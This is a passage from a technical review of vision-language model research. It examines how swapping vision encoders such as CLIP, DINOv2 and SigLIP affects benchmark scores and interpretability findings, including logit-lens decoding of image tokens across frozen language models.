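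The quantity of training data can move a score and an internal measurement in opposite directions. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* trained its 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO encoder on two billion web images and also on eight billion. With the longer training, a language model using the encoder improved from 23.6 to 36.4 on OCRBench, a test of reading. But a linear layer trained on the frozen encoder to label the regions of a picture dropped from 49.1 to 42.1, and results on a similar test of depth also got worse. Swapping between encoders with different amounts of training could produce the same pattern, which would look like an effect of the objective. McKinzie and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about AIM because the amounts of training data differed.

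Whether a larger encoder reads text better depends on its training images. Web-DINO encoders trained on ImageNet alone scored between 4.4 and 4.9 on OCRBench at every size from one to five billion parameters. When the encoders were trained on web images, the score rose from 9.4 to 22.1 over the same range. Larger encoders also usually produce wider vectors, so the connector has more weights and can do more to translate them before the language model's first layer. That could make image tokens decodable at earlier layers without any change in the language model.

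### Resolution, image tokens and padding

Higher resolution usually brings more image tokens, but the two can be varied separately. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* resampled every encoder's output to 576 positions, so the language model always received the same number of tokens. Raising SigLIP's resolution from 224 to 384 pixels still increased its average on text and charts from 39.5 to 53.5, and the extra detail must account for that gain. Its score on general questions rose only about 2 points. McKinzie and colleagues varied both resolution and token count and found that scores rose with either.

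The number of image tokens matters especially for internal measurements. Attention weights sum to one, so adding image tokens can increase the share of attention that goes to the image even if the model treats each token as before. Suppose a text position attends equally to 60 text tokens and to every image token. The image receives 81 per cent of the attention with 256 image tokens and 92 per cent with 729. Each token also covers a smaller part of the picture when there are 729, so a patch that contained a whole cup may now contain only its handle, and different words will describe it.

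Encoders with the same input resolution can produce different numbers of image tokens. Karamcheti and colleagues compared four encoders at 224 pixels, but their ImageNet classifier used 16-pixel patches while the others used 14-pixel patches. The language model therefore received 196 image tokens from the classifier, instead of 256.

How the software makes an image square can also matter. When a 16:9 photograph is padded to a square, more than 40 per cent of the result is padding. On LLaVA-1.5's grid of 24 × 24 patches, with the padding split between top and bottom, 240 of the 576 image tokens contain no part of the photograph. These tokens have no content for a word to name, so they lower decodability for reasons unrelated to the encoder. Squashing the photograph avoids this but makes each patch cover a region almost twice as wide as it is high, which matters when a researcher compares a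 token with the object at its position. Karamcheti and colleagues found that squashing worked best for CLIP, while squashing and padding did about equally well for SigLIP, so the same preprocessing may suit one encoder better than another. However, the overall advantage of squashing was not significant by their threshold ($p = 0.0176$).

*VideoLLaMA 3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison in which several of these factors vary together. The team needed an encoder for a model that handles images and video, and tested three with frozen weights, each at its pretraining resolution: CLIP at 336 pixels, SigLIP at 384, and DFN, a CLIP-style encoder trained on filtered web data, at 378. The three scored within 1.5 points of one another on GQA and AI2D. SigLIP beat CLIP by 4.1 points on the chart benchmark and 6.5 on the document benchmark, and the team chose it.

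That is a sensible way to choose an encoder, but SigLIP's lead over CLIP could come from its higher resolution, its extra 153 tokens, its size or its training data. Comparing SigLIP with DFN narrows this down. Both produce 27 × 27 patches at nearly the same resolution, and DFN is the larger network, yet DFN scored 6.0 and 8.2 points below SigLIP on the same two benchmarks, and about 2 points below CLIP. All three encoders were trained with language supervision, so the most likely reason is the kind of images and captions they learned from.

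### The layer that the connector reads

Researchers also have to choose which encoder layer's output to pass to the connector. Karamcheti and colleagues used the penultimate layer, while *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* used the last one for every encoder. McKinzie and colleagues ran only 20 of the 24 layers of their smallest AIM.

Using the same layer number for every encoder may be unfair. DINOv2's patch-level loss shapes the patch outputs of its last layer, but CLIP's loss doesn't constrain those outputs. Using the last layer of both could therefore lower CLIP's scores and make its image tokens harder to decode, even though CLIP's second-to-last layer has better vectors. Choosing the best layer for each encoder avoids this problem but requires a search, and the layer with the best benchmark scores might not be the easiest to decode.

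### CLIP and DINO on the same images

Training both kinds of encoder on the same images removes the most serious of these confounds. Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale, using images from DataComp, a public web collection, cropped to 224 pixels. Both encoders were the smaller "Base" size with 16-pixel patches. Each was trained on 200 million images, counting repeats, which is one sixty-fourth as many as OpenAI's CLIP was trained on.

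They trained linear classifiers on these encoders and on the published CLIP and DINO. The table gives CLIP's lead in percentage points:

| Classification test | Published encoders | Same images and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Flowers | 6.5 | −2.0 |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.9 | 9.3 |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 19.6 | 20.6 |

Matching the data removed CLIP's advantage on ImageNet and on flowers, but CLIP still led by about 20 points on car models. Liu and colleagues conclude that language supervision helps with fine distinctions in general, but the flower result doesn't fit that conclusion. A narrower explanation is that captions help with the distinctions people write down, and people who post pictures of cars often give the make and model.

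They also searched the training set for pairs of images that one encoder represented as similar (cosine above 0.8) and the other as different (below 0.5). In their examples, the pairs that only CLIP represented as similar shared a kind of object or a piece of text, and DINO's shared colours or a visual style. The cutoffs may not mark the same degree of similarity in both encoders, but the examples suggest that language supervision changes which images an encoder represents as similar, even when the training images are the same.

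Inside LLaVA-1.5, the remaining difference was in reading text, where CLIP led by 7.5 points. Liu and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint using the same validation questions on which they report scores, so gaps of a few tenths elsewhere are not meaningful, but a 7.5-point gap is probably too large to come from that choice. When they replaced CLIP's text encoder with a frozen copy of Vicuna, the language model on which LLaVA-1.5 is normally built, the average fell slightly, from 41.4 to 40.5. Matching images to a language model's representation of the captions therefore did not produce a more useful encoder.

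*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* repeated the comparison with much larger encoders. It trained CLIP and Web-DINO at five sizes on the same two billion web images, giving the captions only to CLIP. Each frozen encoder then went into a model built on Llama-3 8B, with Cambrian-1's training procedure and sixteen benchmarks. These are the averages for two of the four benchmark groups, calculated from the full results in the paper's appendix:

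| Encoder parameters | Text and charts: CLIP | Text and charts: Web-DINO | Vision-centric: CLIP | Vision-centric: Web-DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36.5 | 23.3 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| 2 billion | 36.1 | 26.8 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| 3 billion | 36.8 | 28.3 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| 5 billion | 34.9 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 59.8 |
| 7 billion | 35.3 | 31.4 | 55.4 | 61.5 |

With one billion parameters, CLIP led Web-DINO by 13 points on questions about text and charts. With seven billion, it led by 4, mostly because Web-DINO improved, though CLIP's score also fell by about 1 point. The paper reports that the gap closed when the largest Web-DINO saw eight billion images. On vision-centric questions, Web-DINO was ahead at every size, and its lead grew from about 1 point to 6.

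CLIP's flat scores are harder to interpret. The researchers used the same training recipe at every size, and it may not suit the largest models. They also took features from the last layer, which may have lowered CLIP's scores at every size. Too little data is a less likely cause, since a published encoder of the same type, trained on 12.8 billion images, scored only 37.3 on text and charts.

Researchers tested where Web-DINO's ability to read comes from by using a small vision-language model to select training images that contain text. A 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO scored 26.8 on text and charts after training on the full collection. It scored 33.2 when trained on the half of the collection that contains any readable text, and 40.4 when trained on the 1.3 per cent that shows charts, tables or documents. The CLIP encoder of the same size scored 36.1. Every run covered two billion images,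 counting repeats, so the last run used each image about 77 times. CLIP's training images were not selected this way, so the comparison is no longer matched, and a CLIP encoder trained on the same documents might score even higher. But the experiment shows that changing only the training images can shift reading scores by more than the 9 points that separated CLIP from Web-DINO at this size.

Results also differ between image-only objectives. The same paper trained masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, on the same web images. At five billion parameters, the masked autoencoder averaged 32.7 on text and charts, between Web-DINO's 30.2 and CLIP's 34.9. So part of the gap between CLIP and DINO comes from DINO's particular objective, not from the lack of captions.

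In both matched studies, language supervision helps most with reading text and makes little difference on general questions. The advantage shrinks as image-only encoders get larger and are trained on more images. But the encoders in most vision-language models have 300 to 400 million parameters, fewer than the smallest encoder in the table, where the gap was widest. At those sizes, replacing CLIP with an image-only encoder probably still makes the model somewhat worse at reading text, even if both encoders were trained on the same images.

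### Predicting which encoder will suit a language model

In *Law of Vision Representation in MLLMs*, Yang, Zhai and colleagues (2024) propose two properties that make an encoder's vectors useful, which researchers could measure directly instead of listing every difference between encoders. Their alignment score is the average log-probability that the language model gives to the words of the correct caption after only the connector has been trained. Their correspondence score measures how often the encoder's vectors match a point in one picture, such as an animal's ear, to the same point in another. A quadratic formula in the two scores explained 94 per cent of the variation in performance among 15 encoder set-ups on four vision benchmarks, and 84 per cent on four that they class as text-based.

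These figures are less impressive than they look. The formula has six free coefficients and was fitted to 15 data points. With random numbers in place of the scores, it still explained 37 per cent of the variation on the vision benchmarks. Alignment alone explained 91 per cent, so correspondence added little. Because the alignment score measures how well the model predicts captions after some training, it is closer to an early benchmark result than to a property of the encoder. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker fit on text to their measurements, which use few images containing writing. They also restrict the method to frozen encoders, because an encoder that keeps training could learn to do part of what the connector does.

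Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*, avoid training altogether. They take 1,000 images with captions, and measure the angles between all pairs of image vectors in the encoder and between all pairs of caption vectors in the language model. They then look for the matching $\pi$ between images and captions that best preserves these distances:

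$$\mathrm{GW} = \min_{\pi} \sum_{x,x',y,y'} \big|\,d_X(x,x') - d_Y(y,y')\,\big|\;\pi_{x,y}\,\pi_{x',y'}$$

Here $d_X$ is the distance between two images and $d_Y$ the distance between two captions, both rescaled to have the same median. A small result means the two sets of vectors have a similar shape, which should make the connector's job easier. The calculation takes about a minute, compared with 68 GPU-hours to train one model. Across 14 encoders, the result had a correlation of 0.66 with the final average score and explained 43 per cent of the variance, while an encoder's accuracy at classifying images without further training explained 21 per cent.

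More than half the variance remains unexplained, and the method uses one vector per image, whereas the language model receives the patches. Li and colleagues tested 18 encoders, but this correlation excludes those without a classification accuracy, including some that are not CLIP-style, so it is of little help in choosing between CLIP and DINOv2. They also found that the encoders ranked similarly with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which suggests that an encoder's usefulness depends only weakly on which language model it is paired with.

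Li and colleagues' results also raise doubts about an explanation in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, which suggests that Web-DINO works well because its representations become more like a language model's as training scales up. The paper supports this with a measure of whether images and their captions have the same nearest neighbours. Among Li and colleagues' encoders, the same type of measure correlated negatively with performance. It may track progress within one family of encoders but fail to rank encoders from different families correctly.

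## What it means for a mechanism to survive a change of encoder

A mechanism is a claim about how a model computes something. It specifies which parts of the model act on which information, at which layers, and what they do to it. For example, when a model names the colour of a sofa, the mechanism might be that attention heads in the middle layers copy the colour from the sofa's image tokens to the last word of the question. That claim could be wrong even if the model named every colour correctly, because correct answers are only evidence of how the model behaves. A mechanism transfers when it holds in one model and also in another that differs in a stated way, which here is the vision encoder.

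Researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks have long debated a broader form of this question, which they call "universality". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses the word to mean that several models develop the same features and circuits. A feature is something a model represents about its input, and a circuit is a set of connected components that together perform a task. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a strong version, in which all networks trained on similar tasks and data develop the same core features and circuits, but reports evidence only for a weaker version.

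*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) shows how both answers can be right. The paper analyzes small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, for example two rotations into one. All their circuits came from a single family, which the paper describes completely, but each network learned an arbitrary selection from that family. The networks share a mechanism if "mechanism" means the family, but not if it means the exact circuit. Anyone who swaps an encoder has to choose between the same two definitions, and should do so before seeing the results.

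### Four strengths of sameness

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways circuits in two models can correspond: in function, position, time of emergence during training, relations to other components, and geometry. Trott treats shared function as the minimum requirement. For encoder swaps, it helps to distinguish four degrees of sameness: the same qualitative pattern, the same relative depth, the same heads or neurons, and the same representations or directions.

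Two models can show the same qualitative pattern even if every detail differs. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, many of which stand for a recognisable concept such as "dog". They applied dictionaries learned from text alone to image tokens in models built on frozen Gemma 2 language models. The directions that responded most strongly matched the image better in later layers than in early ones, both with CLIP and with DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which are trained without text. The pattern therefore survived the change of encoder, whether or not the match improved at the same layer in all three models.

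A mechanism stays at the same relative depth if it sits the same fraction of the way through the network. If the language model stays the same, researchers can compare layer numbers directly. If it changes, they have to rescale the layer numbers, and scaling them in proportion to the total number of layers is only roughly right. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, recorded which texts, out of about 2,000, produced the most similar states at each layer of 24 language models. In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of a text's ten nearest neighbours, whereas two random lists of ten would share 0.05 on average. Layer 30 of the Llama model gave ten different neighbours, six of which matched layer 40 of the Gemma model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the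 later match pairs depths of 94 and 95 per cent, but the earlier one pairs 31 with 48. The models go through similar stages in the same order, but not always at the same relative depths.

It makes little sense to look for the same heads or neurons in separately trained language models. As Trott notes, nothing in training gives head 1 of a layer a different job from head 2, so the numbering is arbitrary. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five models that differed only in their random seed and found that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that disabling such neurons significantly worsened the models' predictions.

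If the language model is frozen, we can ask whether a mechanism survives a change of encoder, because both models contain the same heads with the same weights. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence. It measured how much attention each head gives to image tokens in nine LLaVA-type models. Models from the same language-model family largely shared their "visual heads", while different families had different ones. This suggests that the heads depend on the language model, but all nine models use CLIP, so the study doesn't test a change of encoder. Attention to image tokens also doesn't prove that the model uses the information a head carries about the image. To show that, researchers have to block the head and see whether the answer changes.

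If the representations or directions stay the same, then the direction that stands for "cat" in the language model's space, for example, is the same whichever encoder supplied the image. A frozen language model helps here too. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that the dictionaries of two different models have no built-in correspondence, but a single dictionary can be used for every encoder attached to the same frozen language model.

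Kravets and colleagues tested concept directions by subtracting or adding them at the patches that cover an object and checking whether the model's description changed accordingly. They had trained these models' connectors with an extra loss that pulls image tokens towards the text dictionary. On a scale from 0 to 2, replacing one object with another scored 1.46 with DINOv2, 0.81 with I-JEPA and 0.18 with CLIP. The edits changed only tokens inside the object's box, but the token that responded most strongly to a concept lay inside the box only 20 per cent of the time with CLIP, compared with 93 per cent with DINOv2. A direction such as "cat" may therefore have transferred to the CLIP model despite the low score, even though its location didn't.

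### Critics of universality

Some critics doubt that such directions are the units a model itself uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one model with the same data and different seeds. Only 30 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 entries recurred across seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a model's states rather than a list of the features the model uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, accept that many features don't recur but find that those features contribute little and lie in lower-dimensional regions that do recur. Two dictionaries may therefore describe the same region along different axes, so comparing regions after an encoder swap is safer than counting matching entries.

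A second dispute concerns networks that learn to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ and keep the remainder after division by $n$. Such a network can represent $a$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/n$ for some frequency $f$. Earlier researchers had described two circuits for the sum, which they named the clock and the pizza:

$$\text{clock: } \big(\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b),\ \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \big(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b\big)$$

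The clock algorithm adds the angles, and the pizza algorithm adds the points as vectors. One architecture seemed to learn the clock and another the pizza, which looked like a counterexample to universality even on a trivial task. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the original networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They analysed all neurons of the same frequency together and found the same flat disc in both networks, the shape that the pizza formula predicts. Another architecture, which receives the two numbers side by side, formed a torus instead. The result removes a well-known counterexample, but it doesn't show that every architecture converges. The comparison also shows that two networks can have matching representations even when their individual neurons don't match.

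Results for larger language models are also mixed. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the algorithm behind a task often stays the same while the components that carry it out change. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models with different architectures, each with about a billion parameters, and warns that a circuit found in one large model may not carry over to another developer's model. It suggests looking for regularities within a class of models instead.

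### Every encoder, every model, every method

A mechanism that appears with every encoder tried has been tested only on a few encoders attached to particular language models, and it may not appear with other language models, connectors or training recipes. In Kravets and colleagues' experiments with Gemma 2, image tokens aligned with the text dictionary in later layers whichever encoder was used. With LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, they did not align at any layer unless the connector was trained with the extra loss. Anyone who had swapped encoders on Gemma alone could easily have presented late alignment as a general fact about vision-language models.

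A method can work on every model even if the mechanism it finds differs between them. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) describes a way to find heads whose attention marks the object that a phrase refers to, and validates it on ten models. Each of the ten therefore has some heads of this kind, so the qualitative pattern is the same, but the heads could still sit at different depths in each model or change with the encoder. A method can also create the property being reported. When Kravets and colleagues add their loss, image tokens match the text dictionary from the first layer on with both language-model families. This shows that training can align image tokens with the dictionary. The models trained without the loss show whether the tokens align without it.

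### What an encoder swap can prove

Researchers who find the same mechanism after a swap usually want to draw a conclusion about its cause. The reasoning runs:

1. The swap changes only the encoder.
2. The measurement means the same thing in both models.
3. The mechanism is present in both models.
4. So the cause of the mechanism lies in the language model or the training task.

A swap almost never changes only the encoder, since training data and resolution usually change too. When a mechanism disappears, any of these changes could be responsible. Survival is easier to interpret, because a mechanism that persists through several changes at once has been tested more severely. The connector can also hide differences between encoders. Researchers train a new connector for each encoder, and training pushes each one to produce vectors that the language model can use for the same task. Two encoders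 that represent images very differently could therefore end up supplying similar image tokens. A mechanism's survival can still be attributed to the language model and the task, which shape the connector's training, but it doesn't show that the encoders themselves are alike. The task clearly affects the image tokens. When Krojer and colleagues trained a connector to answer only "top" or "bottom" instead of writing captions, the share of image tokens they could interpret fell by 34 points with the same encoder and language model.

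If the language model is also tuned, a difference may arise because it adapted to the encoder. A similarity is also hard to interpret, because both copies of the language model started from the same weights and light tuning may have changed them little.

A measurement may not mean the same thing in both models, because a method can fail to detect a mechanism that is still present. *Beyond Patching* (2026) finds that the heads that serve many tasks are in early layers in GPT-2 Small and in late layers in Pythia-160M, both small language models. Part of this difference may be an artefact, since the paper reports that Pythia's gradients are noisier, which makes the same test less informative for that model.

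The missing alignment in LLaMA-3.1 could be another such case. In a close relative, LLaMA 3 8B with DINOv2, Krojer and colleagues found fitting words for 77 per cent of image tokens with LatentLens and for 7 per cent with the logit lens. A low result from one method is therefore weak evidence that image tokens in LLaMA models are unlike text. Vector length may explain some of the disagreement, since Krojer and colleagues found that the vectors of image tokens are often ten to a hundred times as long as those of text tokens. LatentLens compares only angles, whereas a dictionary's reconstruction error generally grows with the length of the vector. The connectors were trained differently in the two studies, so these results don't refute Kravets and colleagues, but they are a reason to measure with more than one method.

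Checking that a mechanism is present in both models is harder when one model is much weaker. In Krojer and colleagues' comparison, captions from the DINOv2 models averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for CLIP and SigLIP. A model that can't read the words on a sign has no mechanism for reading them, so we can't learn from it how the mechanism works in models that can. Researchers can address this by using only questions that both models answer correctly. These questions tend to be easy, though, and some don't require the image, so researchers should also drop any that the models answer correctly with the image removed.

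A list of components can also make one mechanism look like several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method to extract 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five Pythia models. They varied only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, yet the connections specific to one worked for the other too. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most conditions shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The equivalent test for an encoder swap is to identify the important heads in the model with CLIP, block the same heads in the model with DINOv2, and see whether it loses the same ability.

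Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not account for what the encoders have in common. CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 are all Vision Transformers that cut images into square patches, and all learned largely from photographs. A mechanism that depends on any of these shared features would survive every swap among them. Swapping encoders also cannot show whether a mechanism depends on the language model or the training task. Testing that requires changing one of those while keeping the encoder.

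### How large a difference counts

Suppose that a model with CLIP and a model with DINOv2 share 60 per cent of their important heads. This is a large difference only if two models with CLIP share many more. The yardstick is a second training run with the same encoder and a different random seed, which changes the connector's starting weights and the order of the training data. With $\bar d$ for the average difference between two runs, on whatever measure the study uses, the part due to the swap is

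$$\Delta = \bar d(\text{CLIP},\text{DINOv2}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,\bar d(\text{CLIP},\text{CLIP}') + \bar d(\text{DINOv2},\text{DINOv2}')\,\big]$$

where the prime marks a run with another seed. The subtraction matters: in Krojer and colleagues' models, a new seed alone replaced about half of an image token's nearest words.

How much models trained from different seeds differ depends on the measure. Trott followed heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine seeds each. Between models of the same size, the growth of this attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99, but the heads formed in different layers. For these heads, a shift of one layer after another change to the model would mean little, but a clear change in timing would be notable.

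Training the connector with a new seed leaves the encoder unchanged. Researchers would need several encoders trained with language supervision and several trained without it to attribute a difference to language supervision rather than to one particular CLIP model.

When a comparison finds no difference, we also need to know whether it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed with their method that the two rules relied on different components. They also calculated that the smallest advantage their main test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

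### An example with nine models

The following numbers are invented. A researcher combines three frozen language models with three encoders and measures decodability, the percentage of image tokens for which a method returns fitting words:

| Invented data | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model A | 67 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| Language model B | 55 | 54 | 41 | 50 |
| Language model C | 40 | 37 | 25 | 34 |
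| Mean | 54 | 52 | 44 | 50 |

Each value splits into four parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}$$

The overall mean $\mu$ is 50. The language-model effect $\alpha_i$ is a row's mean minus 50, which gives +16 for A, 0 for B and −16 for C. The encoder effect $\beta_j$ is a column's mean minus 50, which gives +4 for CLIP, +2 for SigLIP and −6 for DINOv2. The interaction $\gamma_{ij}$ is what remains of a cell's value after subtracting these three parts. For A with DINOv2, the three parts add up to 50 + 16 − 6 = 60, but the value in the table is 66, so the interaction is +6.

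A researcher who tested only language model A would conclude that decodability doesn't depend on the encoder, but with language model C, DINOv2 lowers it by 12 to 15 points. In real models, Kravets and colleagues describe a similar interaction between the encoder and the language model. DINOv2 located concepts accurately with every language model they tried, while CLIP's accuracy varied with the language model.

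But the invented table may not contain an interaction at all. If each value comes from $n$ independently chosen patches and the true share is $p$, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A share of 50 per cent measured on 100 patches has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05$, or 5 points. The difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 7 points. Reducing the standard error of a single share to 1 point would take 2,500 patches. Krojer and colleagues used 100 patches per model, so gaps of a few points between their models could easily be due to chance. Measuring every model at the same places in the same images makes comparisons more precise, because a difficult patch tends to be difficult for all of them.

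With 100 independent patches per value, sampling error alone would produce squared interactions that add up to about 92 on average. Those in the table add up to 82, so sampling error could explain the apparent immunity of language model A. DINOv2's effect of −6 looks real if sampling is the only source of error, which gives it a standard error of 2.3. If retraining a connector with a new seed also moved decodability by about 4 points, the standard error would rise to 2.9. DINOv2's effect would then be about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence because it is the largest of three effects. The language-model effects of +16 and −16 would still be more than five times their standard errors.

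## Reading image tokens with the logit lens under different encoders

Krojer and colleagues ran the kind of nine-model comparison that the example above illustrates with invented numbers. They paired three frozen language models with three image encoders and counted how many image tokens decode into fitting words. The count depends on the method used to turn a vector into words. The most widely used method is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced for text-only models in 2020.

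### From a state to a list of words

To use the logit lens, a researcher applies the model's output matrix to the state at any position and after any layer, not just to the final state at the last position. Write $w_v$ for the row of the output matrix that belongs to vocabulary item $v$. For the image token at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the score of $v$ is

$$s_v = w_v \cdot h_i^{(\ell)}$$

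In practice a researcher

1. runs the image through the model and records the state,
2. computes $s_v$ for every vocabulary item, often after applying the model's final normalisation to the state,
3. sorts the items by score and keeps the top one or the top five.

The logit lens can work before the last layer because each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it. A state near the end of the network lacks only the last few additions, so it is close to what the output matrix normally receives. After the first few layers, most of the additions are missing, and the top words are often meaningless even for ordinary text.

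A simpler method uses the input embedding matrix, whose rows $e_v$ are the vectors that words have when they enter the language model. The connector's outputs enter at the same place, so one might expect an image token that shows a cat to resemble the embedding of "cat". Researchers usually measure the resemblance by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$c_v = \frac{e_v \cdot h_i^{(\ell)}}{\lVert e_v\rVert\,\lVert h_i^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

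The logit lens and cosine similarity use different matrices, and only cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the word's vector, which can change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers in two dimensions, that an image token is (3, 1), the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "the" is (1.5, 1.5). The dot products are 3 for "cat" and 6 for "the", so the logit lens would return "the". The cosines are 0.95 for "cat" and 0.89 for "the", so cosine similarity would return "cat".

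Both methods can return only single vocabulary items, many of which are word fragments. In one of Krojer and colleagues' examples, the vocabulary splits "belfry" into "b", "elf" and "ry", so neither method can return "belfry" for a patch that shows one.

### Neo and colleagues' result with CLIP

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP. They chose 170 photographs, each with one fairly large object, from COCO, a collection in which annotators have marked and named the objects. For every image token on the object, they checked whether the object's name scored highest.

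In the best layer for each photograph, the logit lens gave the right name for an average of 23.7 per cent of the object's tokens. That layer was on average number 25.7 of 33, apparently counting the input as well as the model's 32 layers. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) shows the same progression in LLaVA for individual objects. For tokens on a plate, the lens gives nothing useful in the early layers, then gives "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

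The figure of 23.7 per cent is hard to compare with others. Picking the best layer separately for each photograph raises it, because the choice uses the right answer. Counting only the object's name as correct lowers it, probably by more. For example, Neo and colleagues found "diam" (presumably the start of "diamond") and "cross" on a patterned sweater, and "look" and "gaz" on a child's face. These fit the picture, but the test counts them as failures.

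Neo and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2-VL-2B with 253 photographs. Only 6.5 per cent of the tokens returned the right name, about a quarter of the share in LLaVA. The best layer was again late, on average 25.1 of 29, which is 87 per cent of the way through the network compared with 78 per cent in LLaVA. They suggest that image tokens gradually approach words in models with this design generally, but two models are thin evidence for that. The two also differ in encoder, connector, language model, size and training, so we can't tell which of these caused the drop in correct names.

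Both developers had also trained the language model on images, so it could have learned to turn image tokens into words during that training. If so, the result would be weak evidence of what a language model does with images by default. Krojer and colleagues' frozen models rule this out.

### The design of the nine-model experiment

The three frozen language models were OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, LLaMA 3 8B from Meta and Qwen2-7B from Alibaba. Krojer and colleagues trained each connector for 12,000 steps, with eight images per step, on detailed captions averaging 167 words.

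CLIP and DINOv2 are well matched. Both are the "Large" size and take 336-pixel images, whereas SigLIP takes 384-pixel images and supplies more image tokens. CLIP and DINOv2 still differ in their training images and in how their input is prepared. The software pads photographs to a square for CLIP but squashes them for SigLIP and DINOv2, so only the CLIP models receive tokens with no picture content.

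The researchers drew 100 patches at random from 100 images and recorded their states at nine points: the input, six layers spread over the network and the last two layers. For each state, they gave GPT-5 the top five words and the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. GPT-5 could accept a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to what the box shows) or global (visible elsewhere in the image). A token counts as decodable if GPT-5 accepts at least one of the five words.

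To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 84.4 per cent of them. Some agreement arises by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two judges who answer at random but say "yes" as often as these two do. The reported kappa of 0.68 implies a $p_e$ of about 0.51, so the judge's agreement with the humans is roughly two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. That is adequate for detecting large differences, but the judge still disagrees with the humans on about one verdict in six, and those humans were the paper's authors.

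This standard is much looser than Neo and colleagues'. It counts a token as readable if any of five words is related to a region of nine patches, or even to the rest of the image. The tokens could therefore be equally readable in both studies, even though the share is 60 per cent under this standard and 23.7 per cent under Neo and colleagues'.

### Where the late rise appears

At early layers, the logit lens decoded fewer than 25 per cent of image tokens in all nine models. In six of them the share rose steeply at later layers. With OLMo it reached 60 to 80 per cent at layers 24 and 30, whichever encoder supplied the images. In the other three models it stayed low. The paper gives averages over all nine layers for four combinations, which the table shows in brackets:

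| Frozen language model | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | late rise (34.3%) | late rise | late rise |
| LLaMA 3 8B | late rise | no rise (7.1%) | no rise (7.2%) |
| Qwen2-7B | late rise | no rise (10.8%) | late rise |

The averages are well below the peak of 60 to 80 per cent because six of the nine measured points lie in the first half of OLMo's network. For example, a model with 16 per cent at those six points and 70 per cent at the other three would average 34 per cent. Only the highest average and the three lowest are published, so the other five models fall between 10.8 and 34.3 per cent.

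Every model with CLIP shows the late rise, but three of the six models with another encoder don't. Testing only models with CLIP would have made the rise look like a general fact about language models. Neo and colleagues' finding therefore holds up well across language models with CLIP, but not reliably when the encoder changes.

Language supervision doesn't explain which models fail. SigLIP was trained with it and DINOv2 wasn't, but only one of the three SigLIP models shows a rise, compared with two of the three DINOv2 models. With LLaMA 3, the two encoders gave practically the same average.

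In terms of the earlier decomposition, both the language model and the encoder have an effect, since OLMo does well with every encoder and CLIP does well with every language model. The two also seem to interact. If their effects simply added up, Qwen2 with DINOv2 would average 10.8 + 7.2 − 7.1 = 10.9 per cent, almost the same as Qwen2 with SigLIP, but only the DINOv2 model shows the late rise.

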